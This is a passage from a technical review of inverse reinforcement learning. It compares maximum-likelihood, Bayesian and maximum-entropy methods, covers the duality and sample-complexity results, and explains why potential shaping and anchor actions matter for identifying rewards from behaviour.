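They also addressed feature scaling. If an analyst measures journey time in seconds instead of minutes, an ordinary gradient step changes the policy by a different amount. Their *natural gradient* measures the length of a step by the change in the policy, so the units no longer matter. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with ten trajectories of 100 steps. With the correct features, the average policy error was 0.0051 for the natural gradient, 0.0011 for the ordinary gradient and 0.0473 for Abbeel and Ng's method. When they added random noise to the features, the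 errors rose to 0.0163, 0.1377 and 0.2473 respectively.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, directly compared likelihood with squared error. Their likelihood method, which they credit to Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), differs from MLIRL by taking the maximum over next actions and by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the size of the reward. They tested it against policy matching and MWAL.

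They noted that randomly chosen rewards often make a grid too easy, because an agent can do well just by finding the goal, so they designed two grids with more structure. In one, the agent had to follow a narrow passage past a pit. The demonstrator's policy scored 0.996 there, and likelihood ascent scored 0.987. The other two methods also scored above 0.95 but more often stopped at poor local solutions. In the other grid, the agent had to keep to marked paths, and all three methods came close to the demonstrator's score.

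The methods differed much more clearly on a sailing problem. The task is to reach a destination as quickly as possible while the wind changes, and each move straight into the wind carries a penalty of 100,000. Each method learned from 5,120 trajectories. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs and, in brackets, the share of states where the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action. The demonstrator's total reward was −11.76.

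| Method | Full recursion for the gradient | Policy treated as fixed | One round of the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ascent | −11.76 (93.87%) | −11.76 (93.91%) | −11.76 (94.53%) |
| Policy matching | −1,630.48 (90.90%) | −2,035.15 (91.05%) | −416.44 (93.91%) |
| MWAL | −15,440.31 (83.87%) | −395.45 (85.43%) | −16,814.30 (86.29%) |

The percentages understate the differences. Likelihood ascent and policy matching each have an entry with 93.91% agreement, but one had no loss and the other had a loss of about 400. One move into the wind in about 250 voyages is enough to produce an average loss of 400. This illustrates Arora and Doshi's warning about counting matching actions.

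The columns compare three ways to compute the gradient. In the first, Ratia and colleagues repeat the recursion for F until it converges. In the second, they assume that a small change in the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and then solve for F with a matrix inverse. For a given best policy, both procedures solve the same linear equations. By Neu and Szepesvári's result, the solution is the exact derivative wherever no actions tie, although Ratia and colleagues present the second procedure as an approximation. As expected, likelihood ascent did equally well with both. In the sailing problem, 100 iterations took 332 seconds with the first and 53 seconds with the second.

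A single round of the recursion is an approximation because it leaves out most of the future. It cut the time to 35 seconds, and likelihood ascent still matched the demonstrator's score. MWAL failed in both grids with this approximation. Ratia and colleagues say MWAL's erratic results in the sailing problem need further investigation.

### Maximum likelihood as a special case of Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL multiplies the likelihood of a reward by its *prior*, the probability it had before anyone saw the data, and scales the results to add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*. A prior that is flat over the allowed rewards only rescales the likelihood, so the posterior mode (the reward with the highest posterior probability) is the maximum-likelihood estimate, whichever likelihood is used. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses optimal action values, unlike MLIRL's, so their posterior mode can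 differ from MLIRL's estimate even with a flat prior.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) recommends estimating the reward by the posterior mean rather than the mode, because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative of the rest. The mean minimises the expected squared error of the estimated reward, and the paper approximates it by random sampling. The paper also proves that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss when the true reward is uncertain.

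Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the posterior mode instead of the mean because the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the data. In their example, five states form a chain with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The demonstrator always takes the first action. With a flat prior, returning is the best action in the two leftmost states under the posterior mean reward, whereas the mode reproduces the demonstrator's policy in every state.

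Their larger tests, on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells with ten trajectories of 50 steps, gave more mixed results. Both estimates are available for four of these problems. When the prior was the Gaussian distribution that had generated the weights, the mode was better on every measure. With a flat prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four problems, but the mode's policy lost less value in three of them. The exception was the 32-by-32 grid with 64 features, where the mode's policy lost 1.63 and the mean's lost 0.35. The case for the mode is therefore mainly about behaviour, and there is a reason to prefer the mean when the goal is to recover the weights themselves.

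A good prior helped more than the choice between mode and mean. On the smallest problem, the mode's distance from the true weights fell from 4.45 with the flat prior to 0.83 with the Gaussian one. Choi and Kim also found that natural gradients made policy matching more robust in the small grid but did badly with many features. With 144 features on the 24-by-24 grid, policy matching had a loss of 8.97 with natural gradients and 0.67 with ordinary ones.

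### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum cannot express a reward that depends on a combination of features. Vroman extended MLIRL to such cases with a *modular* method. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the rewards of the individual states, then fits a regression model that predicts these rewards from the features. The model's predictions are the rewards for the next iteration. The model can be a decision tree, a neural network or anything else that maps features to numbers.

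She built a ten-state problem in which only a state that is both red and striped gives a reward. No pair of weights on "red" and "striped" makes the correct first move the best one. MLIRL did worse than random choice there, while the modular method with a decision tree learned to act optimally from a few trajectories. In another test, an agent pushed a block between rooms and earned a reward when either the agent was in the red room or the block was in the blue room, but not both. The modular method succeeded with a neural network and with Gaussian process regression. GPIRL, an earlier method that also uses Gaussian processes, did no better than chance.

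Flexible models need more data. Vroman trained polynomial models of different degrees on small grids with a linear true reward and tested them on new grids. The linear model acted optimally after 5 training examples, but the quadratic and cubic models needed at least 25. She had seen no such overfitting when she tested in the environment that had produced the demonstrations, which was the usual practice at the time.

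### MLIRL as a baseline

MLIRL remains a useful baseline for problems small enough to plan exactly, because it is simple and its result does not depend on an approximate planner. It is poorly suited to large problems. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, describe earlier likelihood methods as heuristics that repeat a full planning computation for every reward update and have no theory of how they behave. Their own algorithm, ML-IRL, updates the policy only partially between reward steps. The two names differ only by a hyphen, and "maximum-likelihood IRL" in a table of results may refer to either algorithm.

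β is one of several settings that can decide such a comparison, especially when the experimenter uses it to turn every method's reward into a policy, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did. Suppose a method correctly ranks L above R but returns rewards of 0.1 and 0. At β = 0.5 the resulting policy picks L only 51% of the time, and the method looks useless. The experimenter can avoid this by reporting the policy that always takes the best action, or by fitting β separately for each method on held-out trajectories.

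The Boltzmann-weighted average can have several solutions, so a comparison should report the starting values and the number of rounds of value iteration. Trajectory length can also affect which method performs better. Maximum entropy IRL trailed in the 16-by-16 grid with 60-step trajectories, but was among the best when Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave it longer trajectories in a driving simulator.

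All methods should also receive the same features, and at least one test should use noisy or incomplete features, since an analyst rarely knows the exact ones. Vroman's polynomial models are a reason to also test the learned rewards in an environment that did not supply the demonstrations. Without this test, a reward that only fits the recorded states can score as well as one that also works in a new environment.

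## Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy compared

Maximum entropy IRL, one of the methods compared with MLIRL above, starts from a principle that does not involve the likelihood of actions. With a linear reward and the soft Bellman equation, maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same reward weights if transitions are deterministic, but can give different weights from the same log if transitions are random.

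Except where stated, β is 1 in this section, and tasks have a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

### The most random policy that matches the features

As in Abbeel and Ng's method, a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features gets the same average reward as the demonstrator under any reward weights. Many policies usually match these averages.

Suppose the commuter has a third option, a river road that takes 13 minutes and has two lights. In ten trips the commuter takes the ring road seven times and the centre three times, which averages 13.8 minutes and 1.2 lights. A policy with those frequencies matches the averages, but so does a policy that takes the ring road four times in ten and the river road six times, as does any mixture of the two policies.

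In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy. Among the distributions that fit the known facts, they chose the most random one because it adds the fewest assumptions. In the example, this gives the ring road a probability of 0.554, the river road 0.292 and the centre 0.154. The entropy is 0.975, compared with 0.611 and 0.673 for the two policies above.

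These three probabilities also form a Boltzmann policy, with k = 1.32 when the weight on a minute is −1. Maximum likelihood gives the same k, because the slope of the log-likelihood is zero when the model's expected number of lights equals the recorded average of 1.2. Both methods therefore predict the river road for 29% of trips, although the driver never took it. No value of k makes this intermediate route rare while the other two remain common.

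### Random transitions and the 2008 model

The 2008 model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For random transitions, the obvious extension multiplies this by the probability of what the environment did:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)) × Π_t T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

Suppose a driver cares only about travel time, with a reward of −1 per minute. The main road always takes 15 minutes. A shortcut over a level crossing takes 11 minutes if the crossing is open and 35 if it is closed. Each is equally likely, so the shortcut averages 23 minutes. If the main road has a weight of 1, the shortcut with the crossing open has a weight of 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3, and the shortcut with it closed has almost none. The formula gives the shortcut a probability of 96%, although it is eight minutes slower on average. It also implies that the crossing is nearly always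 open when the driver gets there, although the known chance is one half.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the error as a "log cost". The modelled agent can obtain a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. Here the penalty is only 0.69, while the outcome is worth four minutes.

This also distorts the inferred reward. Let the reward be −w per minute. For any w, the formula gives the main road a probability of at most 56%, so it cannot reproduce a driver who takes the main road nine times in ten to save time. The closest fit is w = 0.067. The Boltzmann policy with soft action values uses the average times of 15 and 23 minutes, and fits the same driver exactly with w = ln 9 / 8 = 0.275.

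The *Primer* traces the problem to maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. This is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy".

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed it. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent has observed so far:

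H(π) = E[−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)]

The policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the features is the Boltzmann policy under the soft Bellman equation. The maximum-entropy principle is still used. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents.

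Ziebart and colleagues (2010) give a further reason to prefer this policy. They prove that the maximum causal entropy policy always gives a forecaster who knows only the average features the smallest worst-case loss, provided those averages are correct. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the choice made. In the three-route example, the maximum entropy forecast has an average loss of 0.975 per trip, whichever matching policy the driver follows. A forecast of 0.7 for the ring road and 0.3 for the centre would have an infinite loss if the driver took the river road even once.

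They also tested the method on imperfect demonstrations, five 100-step flights in which a simulated helicopter hovered under noisy control. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, produced a poor controller because no cost function made a trajectory with the demonstrated features optimal. The controller optimal for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, measured by the true cost.

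### Duality

The maximum causal entropy problem contains no reward. One appears when we replace the matching constraints by penalties. Attach a multiplier to each feature, collect the multipliers in a vector θ, and solve

min_θ max_π H(π) + θ · (feature totals of π − feature totals of the demonstrator)

For a fixed θ, the inner problem is to maximise the reward θ · φ plus an entropy bonus. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights. Let J(θ) be the highest attainable total of reward and entropy, averaged over starting states, and let φ_D be the demonstrator's average feature totals. The outer problem is then

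min_θ J(θ) − θ · φ_D

*Min-max IRL* compares the highest attainable total reward with the demonstrator's total reward, and seeks the reward function under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal.

The objective is convex because, for any one policy, reward plus entropy is a linear function of θ, and J is the maximum of these functions over all policies. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum.

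Zeng and colleagues linked this problem to maximum likelihood in 2022. In their bilevel maximum-likelihood IRL, an outer problem maximises the discounted log-likelihood and an inner problem finds the optimal policy for the current reward. They prove that, for linear rewards, this is the Lagrangian dual of the maximum entropy problem, the same construction as above. They also prove strong duality (the two problems have the same optimal value), so the highest expected log-likelihood is minus the highest entropy. The theorem as printed lacks the minus sign, which is needed because the log-probability of a discrete action cannot be positive. In the three-route example, the log-likelihood per trip at k = 1.32 is indeed −0.975.

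Zeng and colleagues conclude from this result that the likelihood is concave in θ, so any stationary point is a global maximum. The argument requires a linear reward. The *Primer* notes that the maximum entropy justification no longer applies with a neural network, although the method seems to work well in practice.

### The return decomposition

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly how the two objectives differ on a finite log. Under the soft Bellman equation, the log-probability of a recorded action is

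log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[V(s_t+1) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_t)

The expected value of the next state can differ from the value of the state that actually followed. Call the difference luck:

δ_t = V(s_t+1) − E[V(s_t+1) | s_t, a_t]

Substituting it gives

log π(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_t+1) − V(s_t) − δ_t

When we add up the steps, the sum telescopes: each V(s_t+1) cancels the −V(s_t+1) from the next step. Only the value of the starting state remains, because the value after the last step is zero. The starting value is J(θ) plus the luck of starting there. With Δ for the total luck, including that of the start,

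−Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) = [J(θ) − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)] + Δ

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the trajectory, and the bracket is its min-max loss. (With discounting, the values cancel only if the log-probability of step t has a weight of γᵗ. Zeng and colleagues include this weight, whereas MLIRL's likelihood does not.)

If the model has the right transition probabilities, luck averages to zero whatever policy the demonstrator follows, so the two losses are equal in expectation. Because the gradient of J(θ) is the model's expected feature totals, the gradient of the expected log-likelihood is again the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's.

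When transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the environment adds no randomness to a trajectory, so the maximum-likelihood and maximum-entropy losses agree on any set of demonstrations, however small. Each trajectory then has probability exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − J(θ)), which is the 2008 maximum-entropy model. A random starting state causes little difficulty, because the analyst can run the model from the recorded starting states.

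Random transitions leave a correction that can be large. Suppose the driver takes the main road nine times and the shortcut once. Maximum likelihood uses only these choices, so it gives w = 0.275 whether the crossing was open or closed. Min-max IRL matches the average recorded time. If the crossing was closed, the average is 17 minutes, which a policy matches by taking the shortcut a quarter of the time, giving w = 0.137. If the crossing was open, the average is 14.6 minutes. No policy can match this, because the lowest expected time is 15 minutes, on the main road. The min-max loss then keeps falling as w grows, so there is no finite estimate.

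The 2010 theorem by Ziebart and colleagues requires, among other conditions, that the feature averages be achievable. They noted that this condition holds if the analyst also computes the demonstrator's averages with the known transition probabilities. Here that means counting the shortcut as 23 minutes whatever happened, which gives an average of 15.8 and again w = 0.275. In a longer task, this calculation requires estimating the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator might reach.

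### Where convexity is lost

The min-max loss of a recorded trajectory is convex in θ. The luck term is not necessarily convex, because it adds one state value and subtracts others. Each state value is convex, so subtracting it contributes a concave term.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-step example to prove that this can spoil the likelihood. The agent starts in state x, and the first step gives no reward. Action a leads to state y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a gives reward θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, while b gives none. The data consist of a single trajectory in which the agent chose b, arrived in y and chose a. The luck is V(y) minus the average of V(x) and V(y), or (V(y) − V(x))/2.

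The table splits the negative log-likelihood at three points on a straight line. The last column is given, and the other two columns follow from the decomposition.

| Weights (θ_x, θ_y) | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

A convex function is never higher at the midpoint of an interval than at both ends. The min-max loss satisfies this condition, but the negative log-likelihood rises to 1.643 at the midpoint because of the luck term, so it is not convex. If the log also contained a trajectory in which b led to x, the luck of the two transitions would cancel and the combined loss would be convex.

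The example is compatible with the 2022 theorem because Zeng and colleagues define their likelihood as an expectation over the demonstrator's trajectories. Luck averages out in that expectation, and the function is concave. An analyst with a finite log maximises a different function. The *Primer* had already pointed out in 2022 that the telescoping step fails for a finite sample, though it called the step a reasonable approximation for large samples.

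The difference can be hard to see from the update rule. An algorithm that subtracts the model's feature totals from the recorded ones performs gradient descent on the min-max loss, even if it is called maximum likelihood. The algorithm of Zeng and colleagues uses sampled versions of these totals. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded data requires the gradient of each recorded choice's likelihood, which MLIRL computes with its own recursion.

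It is unclear how much the loss of convexity matters in practice. The counterexample has only one trajectory, and as a log grows, the effects of chance average out and the likelihood approaches the concave expected likelihood. A rise between two points also does not prove a second peak. But without convexity, gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to end at the best fit. One precaution is to minimise the min-max loss first and start the likelihood search from the result.

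### How many trajectories are enough

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the error of min-max IRL after n independent trajectories. Their main theorem assumes that

- the reward is linear in d bounded features, and the weights lie within a known distance of zero;
- every change of the weights changes the behaviour;
- n exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem.

The theorem holds even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, in which case it measures the error relative to the weights with the best expected fit. It also does not require the trajectories to cover every state, unlike earlier guarantees for recovering the weights.

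Under these conditions, the squared error of the weights falls as 1/n, so the error halves when the log becomes four times as long. Errors count more in directions where changing the weights has a larger effect on behaviour.

The predictions improve at a similar rate, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable a trajectory is under the demonstrator's policy than under the fitted one. The bound on its excess over the best achievable level also falls as 1/n. Earlier bounds on the corresponding loss fell as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduced them by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

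The constant in front of 1/n is the *effective dimension*. If the model is right and transitions are deterministic, it equals d, the number of weights. Random transitions add a term for the variance they contribute to the feature totals. In the crossing example, with a true w of 0.275, the driver's choices contribute a variance of 5.76 to the minutes per trip and the crossing contributes 14.4. The effective dimension is therefore 1 + 14.4/5.76 = 3.5, although there is only one weight. Maximum likelihood leaves out the crossing's variance, so its effective dimension is 1. With a long log, min-max IRL needs about 3.5 times as many trips for the same precision.

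A lower bound shows that no method can beat the 1/n rate. Even if the analyst already knows the weights to within a small region, for every estimator there are true weights in that region that give at least an even chance of a squared error of c × d/n or more. The lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. The proven constant c is only about 0.00014, so the bound doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

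When transitions are random, the two methods involve a trade-off. Min-max IRL is convex, and efficient algorithms exist if the planning problem is manageable, but it uses data inefficiently because chance transitions add noise to its estimates. Maximum likelihood should make the best use of the data when the model is right, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find its maximum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even in small problems whose states can be listed in a table.

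The paper proves a separate guarantee that applies if the maximum-likelihood weights can be found. It holds for every sample size, but it bounds a weaker measure of distance between trajectory distributions. If the model is wrong, the guarantee can also be vacuous, because it depends on the largest ratio of the demonstrator's trajectory probability to the model's, which may be infinite. The paper contains no experiments, so the practical size of these differences is unknown.

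### When a reward adds something to behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning can also use maximum likelihood, by choosing from some class of policies the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this, too, is a form of min-max IRL. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and define the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

At the last step, the action values are log π(a | s), so the value of the state is the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities, log 1 = 0. Since the next state has value zero, the action values at the step before are also log π(a | s). By the same argument, every earlier state has value zero, and the soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself.

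If all state values are zero, J and the luck are also zero, and the min-max loss of a trajectory equals its negative log-likelihood. This holds for any logged data, whether transitions are random or deterministic. For other inverse temperatures, the reward is log π / β. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write it as β log π because their β is the weight on entropy, the reciprocal of the β used here.

Every clone fitted by maximum likelihood comes with a reward, but this reward only restates the policy. Suppose the commuter can only take the ring road or go through the centre, and a clone takes the ring road 70% of the time. The corresponding rewards are ln 0.7 and ln 0.3. When roadworks add ten minutes to the ring road, these rewards stay the same, so the predicted share remains 70%. A reward based on minutes and lights fits the same behaviour with k = 1.21, but predicts that the commuter will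 now take the ring road about once in ten thousand trips.

A reward model can improve on cloning if it restricts the possible policies to a set that includes the demonstrator's. For deterministic transitions and a correct model, the error bounds for min-max IRL and cloning both scale as d/n, where d is the number of reward weights for IRL and the number of policy parameters for cloning. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the reward has far fewer parameters than a tabulated policy, so IRL needs far less data if the reward's features are right. This advantage disappears if the model allows an arbitrary reward for every state and action, because any policy with positive probabilities is then possible. Cloning is the better choice when a simple policy class contains the demonstrator's behaviour but no reward in the model reproduces it.

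IRL also uses the transition probabilities, which can help even when the learned policy does not reproduce the demonstrator's trajectories. In the three-route example, the fitted policy often takes a road the driver never took, but its feature totals match the driver's, so it does as well as the driver under any weights on minutes and lights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this to estimated totals. If the true reward belongs to the model's class, the loss is at most twice the estimation error plus a term for the entropy bonus. They contrast this with a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues, which shows that the errors of a broad group of cloning methods for continuous actions grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case.

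The remaining advantage, transfer to a changed environment such as the one with roadworks, depends on having the right reward. By the first equation of the return decomposition, log π differs from the reward that produced π only by the expected value of the next state minus the value of the present one. This difference is a form of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged in the given environment. Log π therefore fits behaviour in that environment exactly as well as the true reward does. Only the analyst's decision to build the reward from minutes and lights rules out log π.

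## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

If a policy is observed in only one environment, no amount of data is enough to distinguish the reward that produced it from many other rewards, including the policy's own logarithm.

### The identifiability theorem

Let Φ, the *potential*, be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping changes the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

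At each step, the agent receives the potential of its current state and loses the discounted expected potential of the next state. On average, each loss cancels what the agent receives one step later, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action can change that.

With the transition probabilities, discount factor and β fixed, two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy (the Boltzmann policy under the soft Bellman equation) if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this theorem to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the version for entropy-regularised agents in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

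To see that shaping leaves the policy alone, add Φ(s) to every action value in state s. The log-sum-exp of a set of values rises by Φ(s′) when each of them does, so the right side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ becomes

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

The raised values therefore solve the equation for r̃, which has only one solution. The values of all actions in a state rise by the same amount, so the action probabilities stay the same.

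For the converse, suppose rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same policy π. Since log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), each of them satisfies

r_i(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes log π. What remains is potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Cao and colleagues also give a counting argument. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but only n(k − 1) choice probabilities are free, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the state values. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states the actions lead to.

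More demonstrations cannot determine the potential Φ. If every state and action has its own reward weight, shaping the reward with any potential leaves the likelihood unchanged. The slope in these directions is zero, so gradient ascent never moves along them, and the fitted reward keeps whatever potential the random starting weights contained. Replacing the log-sum-exp with the maximum or with MLIRL's average makes no difference, since both also rise by Φ(s′) when all the action values at s′ do.

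### A jammed door

An agent in one of two rooms, A and B, can stay or move to the other room. The discount factor is 0.5, β is 1, and the true reward is zero everywhere, so the agent chooses each action half the time. A potential function assigns 0 to A and 4 to B.

| Room and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 4 = −2 |
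| B, stay | 0 | 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| B, move | 0 | 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4 |

Under the shaped reward, A has a value of 1.386 and B a value of 5.386. Staying in A is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 0.693, and moving is worth −2 + 0.5 × 5.386 = 0.693. In B, both actions are worth 4.693, so the shaped reward fits the indifferent agent perfectly.

Then the door jams, so that both actions at A lead back to A. Under the shaped reward, the two actions now differ only in their immediate rewards, 0 and −2, so the predicted probability of staying is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The true probability is still 0.5. A potential of −4 at B would give a prediction of 0.12, and other potentials give every value between 0 and 1. All of these potentials are compatible with any log from before the jam, however long.

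The shaped reward fails because it has the old transition probabilities built into it. The −2 for moving is the penalty for arriving in B, and the modelled agent still receives it when moving no longer takes it there. Ng, Harada and Russell, as Cao and colleagues recall, showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment if the reward depends on the transition that actually occurs. An attempt to move that ended back in A would then earn the same reward as staying. But an analyst who fits a reward defined on states and actions doesn't know how much of the −2 was the penalty for arriving in B.

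### Scale and patience

The trade-off between β and the size of the reward in the 8-in-10 example also occurs in longer tasks. Doubling every reward and halving β doubles every action value Q, so βQ and the policy stay the same. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set the demonstrator's β to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. This choice does not affect predictions of the same person's behaviour elsewhere, provided that person remains equally consistent. It does matter when comparing two people, because a larger fitted weight may only mean that one person chooses more consistently.

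The discount factor is also an assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy with positive probabilities, any discount factor below 1 and any choice of state values, some reward fits the policy exactly. Suppose an office worker cycles to work eight days in ten, drives on the other two, and gets fitter by cycling. With γ = 0.and β = 1, the ride itself must be worth 1.386 more than the drive. With γ = 0.9, the two trips can be equally pleasant if being fitter is worth 1.54, because 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.386. If cycling stopped improving fitness, the worker would still cycle eight days in ten under the first model, but only five in ten under the second.

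How much any of this matters depends on what the analyst wants the reward for. The table follows from the theorem and covers tasks that the agent cannot cut short. (If the agent can leave, and leaving is known to pay nothing, then adding a constant to all the other rewards makes it stay longer.)

| Use of the reward | Constant added to every reward | Larger rewards, smaller β | Potential shaping |
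|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the agent in the recorded environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Finding the best policy there | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Predicting the agent after the transitions change | harmless | harmless | can mislead |
| Ranking states by their immediate reward | harmless | harmless | can mislead |
| Comparing the strength of two people's preferences | harmless | can mislead | can mislead |

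The size of the ambiguity also depends on how the demonstrator is assumed to choose actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) cites work comparing the rewards compatible with an entropy-regularised agent to those compatible with other kinds of agent, including a perfectly optimal one. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour does not reveal even the sizes of the differences between action values. Uncertainty about how rational the demonstrator is adds a further ambiguity, which a later section covers.

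### Fixing one reward in every state

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity with an *anchor action*, an action whose reward the analyst fixes in advance for every state. Kang's example is Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the analyst takes the replacement cost as given.

The anchor a₀ has reward g(s), which is often zero. Magnac and Thesmar showed that once g is fixed, the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine every other reward. Kang's proof has three steps, and this report adds β and g to them.

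1. **Turn choice probabilities into value differences.** Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann policy gives Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = (1/β) [log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)]. This is the *Hotz–Miller inversion*, after work by Hotz and Miller in 1993.
2. **Solve for the state values.** The Boltzmann formula for the anchor gives V(s) = Q(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a₀) = g(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′). Together they give V(s) = g(s) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′). No unknown reward appears in this equation, and discounting makes its right side a contraction, so it has exactly one solution.
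3. **Recover the rewards.** The state values give Q(s, a₀), the inversion gives the other action values, and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In the two rooms, staying is the anchor, with a reward of zero. The second step gives V = 0.693 + 0.5V in each room, so V = 1.386. Moving then has an action value of 0.693. Its reward is therefore 0.693 − 0.5 × 1.386 = 0, which is correct.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because every policy with positive probabilities fits some anchored reward. For the same reason, a wrong anchor cannot be detected from a log of a single environment. Suppose the agent actually received the shaped rewards, including 2 for staying in B. Its behaviour before the jam would be identical, the anchored estimate would again be zero everywhere, and the analyst would predict 0.5 after the jam when the truth was 0.88. An error in the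 anchor that is the same size in every state only adds a constant to all the rewards, but one that varies from state to state acts as a potential. The anchor is therefore a substantive assumption about the agent when it is used to make predictions about a changed environment.

The agent must also choose the anchor often enough for its probability to be estimated. If the agent chooses it once in a thousand visits, a log of a few hundred visits may not include that choice. The estimated probability would then be zero, and its logarithm minus infinity.

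Other conventions work the same way. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Two special cases are an anchor action, where the policy always takes the same action, and requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares criterion to pick one reward from the compatible family, and they point out that this does not remove the ambiguity.

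### Rewards that depend on the state alone

If we assume that the reward depends only on where the agent is, and not on what it does there, a potential can go undetected in the reward only if its expected value at the next step is the same for every action. Kang states that the data therefore determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have this property. The two rooms meet this condition because staying in A leads to Φ(A) and moving leads to Φ(B), so the two potentials have to be equal.

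The condition fails when part of the state is beyond the agent's control. A commuter's choice of route has no effect on tomorrow's weather, so we cannot infer from a log of routes how much the commuter dislikes rain in itself. The same problem arises, less obviously, for an agent on a chessboard that must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so we cannot infer from its moves whether it prefers black ones.

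Assuming a state-only reward restricts the behaviour that the model can explain, whereas an anchor does not. Suppose someone stays put 70% of the time in both room A and room B because moving is tiring. No state-only reward fits this behaviour, because staying in A more often than not would require A to be the better room, and staying in B more often than not would require B to be better. The data can therefore contradict the assumption, which makes it easier to criticise than an anchor but also easier to get wrong.

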